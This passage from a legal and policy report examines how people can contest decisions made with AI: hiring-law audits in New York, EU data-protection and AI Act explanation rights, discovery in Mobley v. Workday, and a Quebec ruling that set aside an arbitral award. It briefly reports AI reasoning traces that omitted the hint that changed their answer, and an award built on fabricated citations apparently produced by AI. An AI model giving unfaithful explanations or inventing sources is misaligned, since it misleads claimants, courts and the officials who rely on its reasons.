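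Smaller companies may have the opposite problem, with an owner on paper who does nothing specific. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports without giving figures that teams tend to point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording who reviews the output, what they can decide, when they should step in and what happened when the system went wrong. A tribunal would learn much more from those records than from a chart.

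### What New York's auditors found

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state auditors called the enforcement "ineffective".

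The department had found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. The department made little use of its formal investigation procedure or the help available from the city's technology office.

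The 17 problems are only potential violations. The sample may also overstate compliance, because the 32 companies came from lists of those that had published an audit, which would leave out any employer that ignored the law completely. Employers can also avoid the law by how they describe their process, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. A company whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several is outside the law, whereas Colorado's act would cover the same company if the score affected the outcome.

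The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources kept it dependent on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the problems the auditors had found. This seems a mistake, because a low number of complaints is poor evidence of compliance. Candidates mostly rely on the employer's notice to learn that software screened them, so an employer that sends no notice also prevents most complaints against it.

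The Comptroller has also audited public agencies' own use of AI. A 2023 audit of New York City found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" at agencies including the police and children's services. By April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). It had written definitions and guidance and set up a steering committee, but had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for public concerns. Risk assessments were voluntary, and agencies reported their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, but without a full inventory nobody can tell whether that reflects better reporting or more tools.

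The city council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess the agencies' tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by September the city had budgeted for six posts and announced nothing further about its work. State agencies are not obviously ahead. Government Technology reports that an audit of four of them, covering 2019 to 2024, found that safeguards had not kept pace with the technology. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025) reports that the agencies were largely left to regulate their own use of AI.

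These audits cover one state and mostly concern older kinds of software, so they do not show how a European regulator would handle language models. They do suggest that a legal duty achieves little if the regulator has no staff to check compliance. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to enforce the state's new act in the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many offenders it allowed time to comply, but this requirement expires at the start of 2030, after only two reports.

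## How a disputed explanation is examined and by whom

A regulator with less than one full-time post will not look into a single refusal letter, so a claimant who thinks the stated reason is wrong usually has to challenge it herself. The mechanisms open to her depend on where she lives, and they differ in who may use them, what the institution has to produce, and who loses if it produces nothing convincing. The rule on who loses matters more with language models, because sometimes nobody can give a convincing account.

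### Explanations under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Article 15 lets the person ask the organisation controlling the data for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

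An institution can usually name an employee who approved the result and argue that the decision was not "solely" automated. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided scores and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have faced a lender that could not explain the score and an agency that said it had made no decision.

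A caseworker who approves a draft letter after two minutes seems to draw on it about as strongly as the decision-maker in the ruling drew on the score. But that score came from a separate company, and a court would have to extend the ruling to cover a draft letter when the caseworker could have opened the file.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union described what explanation the person affected by a decision should receive. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The company told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. It claimed that a trade secret prevented it from telling her more. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019,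 but the city of Vienna refused to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already done enough.

CK then went to another Vienna court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought the company should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had given CK for each factor, and the ranges within which people received the same value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

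The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to a concise explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had shown her, the company also had to explain the difference.

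Complexity is no excuse under this ruling, which is awkward for an agency that uses a language model. A reasoning trace describes many steps, but in the hint tests traces often left out the hint that had changed the answer. An explanation of how different data would change the decision is more promising, because the agency can check it by editing the file and running the claim again, as VERDICT did with patients' records.

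An organisation that claims a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person seeking an explanation may see. The Court of Justice also ruled against an Austrian law that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake. In a benefits dispute, a judge might therefore read the integrator's prompt even if the claimant could not. But the duty to hand over information falls on the organisation that controls the data, normally the agency, which may never have seen the developer's instructions.

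An organisation that gives no convincing explanation breaks the law, and a regulator can order it to comply or fine it, but neither step reverses the original refusal. More than five years after CK won in Austria, her case was still going back to Vienna for a judge to decide what the company had to tell her.

If a caseworker really made the decision, a claimant can still ask for her own data. This probably includes the agent's summary of her claim, since the Court of Justice treated the credit profile as data CK could request. Comparing the summary with her emails may be more useful to her than a general account of the software's logic.

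The European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package on data rules separate from the AI Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. The draft would let companies rely on a contract to justify a fully automated decision even if a person could have made it. It would also let organisations refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. An agency might use this to refuse a request from a claimant collecting evidence for her appeal. The European Parliament and the Council must agree to the changes.

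### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if the decision was not solely automated because an official approved it. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

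Article 86 is closer to Colorado's notice of the software's role than to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling. An agency could probably comply by writing that an AI system compared the documents and drafted a refusal, and that an official approved it because the employer reported a resignation. The article does not expressly require the agency to show that this reason produced the draft.

It isn't clear that anyone can use the right yet. The Omnibus postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is outside that chapter, so read literally it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, and for stand-alone systems they start on 2 December 2027. An agency would therefore have a good argument that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. The exemption for older, unchanged systems could delay the right further.

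### Getting evidence from the supplier

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Derek Mobley's case against Workday shows how far discovery extends when the dispute is about a supplier's software.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Mobley's side first asked for demographic data on the people in Workday's bias evaluations. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted that statement and refused the request. The two sides kept arguing about the company's other tests for another year.

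Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Beeler's order of May 2026 let Workday withhold those tests under attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not sent the results to a regulator. Mobley argued that privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not the underlying facts. Beeler replied that a lawyer's choice of what to test can reveal the lawyer's thinking. According to Favro's *AI Governance*, Beeler accepted that the tests had some value as evidence.

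The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler disagreed. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* adds that Workday had not argued in the case that its tools were unbiased, and that a company relying on favourable test results in court would risk having to disclose the data behind them. District Judge Rita Lin left the order in place on 24 June.

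The plaintiffs had also asked Workday for data about the people who applied to its customers. Beeler refused the request because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. CDF Labor Law (2026) notes that Workday's contract makes the customer the owner of its content. But some subpoenaed third parties had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday instead. The applicants were in much the same position as SCHUFA's borrower, with two organisations each referring them to the other. Beeler only encouraged the parties to work it out.

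The plaintiffs won access to Workday's own filings with two federal agencies about its workforce and its compliance with rules for government contractors. Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring, so Beeler considered the filings relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities.

Missing evidence mostly hurts the applicants here, because they have to prove that the tools put them at a disadvantage. Under the EU's product liability directive, by contrast, a court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce. Missing evidence also hurts Workday somewhat, because the company cannot easily tell a jury that it tested for bias and found none while keeping the tests secret.

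The order gives companies a reason to have lawyers run their most candid tests. Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers and their suppliers, recommends separating those tests from any that regulators require. Audits under laws like New York's would be harder to keep secret. The privilege does not cover raw application data, so plaintiffs' experts could run their own tests if employers supplied the data.

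Prompts written during ordinary work seem harder to protect. Favro describes two earlier cases in which courts refused privilege. One involved 31 documents that a criminal defendant had generated with Claude, and the other involved a spreadsheet of prompts and answers that the court considered a business document.

### Whether the decision-maker wrote the reasons

A losing party can also object that the decision-maker did not write the reasons. This argument succeeded in the Superior Court of Quebec's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). Osman, a care provider, had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health body for the period before Osman's first resident arrived. In August 2025 an arbitrator dismissed the claim because Osman had missed a 90-day deadline for giving notice. Quebec courts cannot set aside an award just because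 the arbitrator got the law wrong, but they can if the arbitration did not follow the procedure the parties had agreed on.

Judge Martin Sheehan did so in April 2026. The parties had chosen this arbitrator and were entitled to his own decision. Sheehan also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because people who try to justify a first impression often find it was wrong. Decision-makers may use clerks, researchers and translation tools, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting.

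The health body objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator used AI. Sheehan answered that the plaintiffs only had to show that this was more likely than not. The award cited an article that nobody could find and three nonexistent court decisions whose case numbers led to unrelated rulings. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn’t Make it Up* explains that these were the only authorities in the award and were central to its legal analysis. If the mistakes had been peripheral, the award might have survived.

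Judges normally keep a decision-maker's deliberations secret. Administrative Law Matters uses the ruling as a guide to when they can be disclosed. If a decision contains invented sources or other signs of generative AI, a court might require the decision-maker to explain how they used it and produce the prompts. Some threshold like this is sensible, because otherwise every losing party would ask for this. But it favours people who hide their use of AI, since an arbitrator who deleted the false citations would leave no obvious sign.

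Such a challenge can fail if the evidence shows that a person made the decision. The health body relied on Canadian immigration cases in which officers had used Chinook, an Excel-based tool. Sheehan pointed out that the applicants in those cases lost because the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision.

Lawyers draw different lessons from the Quebec ruling. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026) describes it as setting guidelines for using AI in awards and, by extension, court judgments. Blake's *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (2026) takes the stricter position stated in its title. A ban would be easier to enforce but goes further than Sheehan, who accepted AI help with drafting.

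The health body lost the award in its favour because of how the arbitrator wrote it, but Osman did not get its money. Sheehan found that enforcing the deadline was not contrary to public policy, so another arbitrator could properly dismiss the claim again.

### Whether the reasons are the agency's own

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside "arbitrary and capricious" decisions by federal agencies. An agency must give its reasons, and judges normally assess the decision on those reasons rather than on ones its lawyers offer later. The reasons must also be genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the census because the official explanation appeared contrived.

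Arvind Salem, a legal research intern, argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* that decisions based on AI may fail this test. The test bars agencies from relying on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider and from ignoring an important aspect of a problem. An agency that follows a model's recommendation cannot know which factors produced it, and the reason the model gives may not be the actual one. Models also learn from social media, including racist remarks that no official could lawfully act on, and suppliers' licence terms often prevent the agency from seeing the training data. An agency could therefore rely on an improper factor without knowing it.

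The hint tests support Salem's point about stated reasons. Salem's argument is weaker when it moves from what influenced the model to what the agency relied on. An official who reads the emails and concludes that the claimant resigned has their own reason, even if a model suggested it first. Courts rarely investigate what an official was thinking and, as Salem acknowledges, check the agency's procedures instead.

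Salem does not want courts to extend that approach to AI, because agencies can avoid using a model but cannot avoid human imperfection. Officials also swear an oath, have civil service and whistleblower protections that let them speak candidly, and work under transparency laws. These are good arguments against letting a model decide alone. They are less persuasive when an official checks the model's reason, because the same oath, protections and laws still apply to that official. A judge can also see the prompts, as happened in the humanities grants case, while nobody can obtain a record of an official's private thoughts.

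The reply works only if the official actually checks the reason. Salem describes an algorithm in Arkansas that reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Anyone who read the file properly would have rejected that reason. A judgement that the employer is more believable is harder to verify, and an official who has read only the agent's summary cannot tell what it left out. Signing the letter does not make up for this, just as Judge McMahon's ruling made the government responsible for ChatGPT's answers without making them good reasons.

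Courts may soon have to examine how federal agencies use AI in rulemaking. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether public comments support or oppose a proposed rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses agents to sort comments. Former officials warn that courts may overturn the resulting rules. An agency would be most vulnerable to a challenge if the software misclassified a serious objection and no official read it.

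If an agency cannot justify a decision, the court normally sends it back to the agency. The agency can then make the same decision with better reasons, so the challenger may win in court and gain only time. Salem's argument concerns federal agencies, whereas a state unemployment office is subject to state law, which often has similar rules.

### When a fresh decision helps

An appeal tribunal that hears a claim again can decide from the evidence whether the claimant resigned, without needing to know why the model refused the claim. For that claimant, this solves the problem of an untrue or unfaithful explanation, if the new decision is independent of the old one. Sheehan cited a legal maxim, "he who decides must hear", which is a fairly good test of that independence.

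A second decision can easily repeat the mistake:

- The reviewer reads the agent's summary instead of the emails and the employer's form. If the summary left out the claimant's account, the reviewer will not see it either.
- The reviewer starts from the refusal letter and looks for support. Participants in the experiments by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in a wrong answer after researching it.
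- The agency asks the same system to check its own work, with the same instructions about whom to believe.
- The employer's form is false and nobody questions the employer, in which case a careful reader could still be wrong.

Article 22 of the GDPR expressly guarantees a right to human intervention only for automated decisions based on a contract or consent. A benefits agency would normally rely on legislation instead, and that legislation has to set its own safeguards. A claimant would need to check whether those safeguards include a new decision by a person.

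A fresh decision also helps only the person who asks for it. An agency can lose every appeal and still leave the faulty instruction in place, much as the department that ran Robodebt corrected individual debts but kept using income averaging.

### The refused claim under each mechanism

| Mechanism | Who may use it | What must be produced | What happens if nothing convincing appears |
|---|---|---|---|
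| GDPR explanation | A person subject to a solely automated decision | The procedure and principles actually applied; trade secrets go to a regulator or court | The organisation breaks the law, but the decision can stand |
| Article 86 | A person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The deployer breaks the law, but the decision can stand |
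| American discovery | A party to a lawsuit | Relevant documents that the other side controls and privilege does not protect | Usually the party with the burden of proof loses |
| Challenge to authorship | A party to the arbitration, in the Quebec case | Signs that the decision-maker did not write the reasons | The decision stands |
| American review of reasons | A person harmed by a federal agency's decision | The agency's reasons and the record behind them | The agency has to decide again |
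| Fresh decision | A claimant who appeals in time | The original evidence | The party who has to prove the disputed fact loses |

No country offers the warehouse worker all of these. In an EU country, she could ask for the agent's summary straight away and argue that a two-minute approval left the decision automated in practice. If she were right, the agency would also have to explain what actually produced the refusal, perhaps by rerunning her claim with the employer's form changed to say she was dismissed. If the agent had sent the letter itself, she would not need to argue that the decision was automated.

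In the United States, she would probably do best to go straight to the appeal tribunal, where she could describe the conversation with her manager and challenge the employer's version. The Workday order suggests that if she sued the integrator, she might not obtain tests designed by its lawyers. The Quebec argument would help her more if the letter quoted an email that was not in the file. Without a discrepancy like that, she would have little ground for demanding the caseworker's prompts.

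The outcome may still depend on who has to prove what happened. If the manager denies telling her not to come back and the emails are ambiguous, the tribunal has to decide whom it believes. If it cannot decide, she would get her benefit back under a rule that makes the employer prove she resigned, but not under one that makes her prove she was dismissed.
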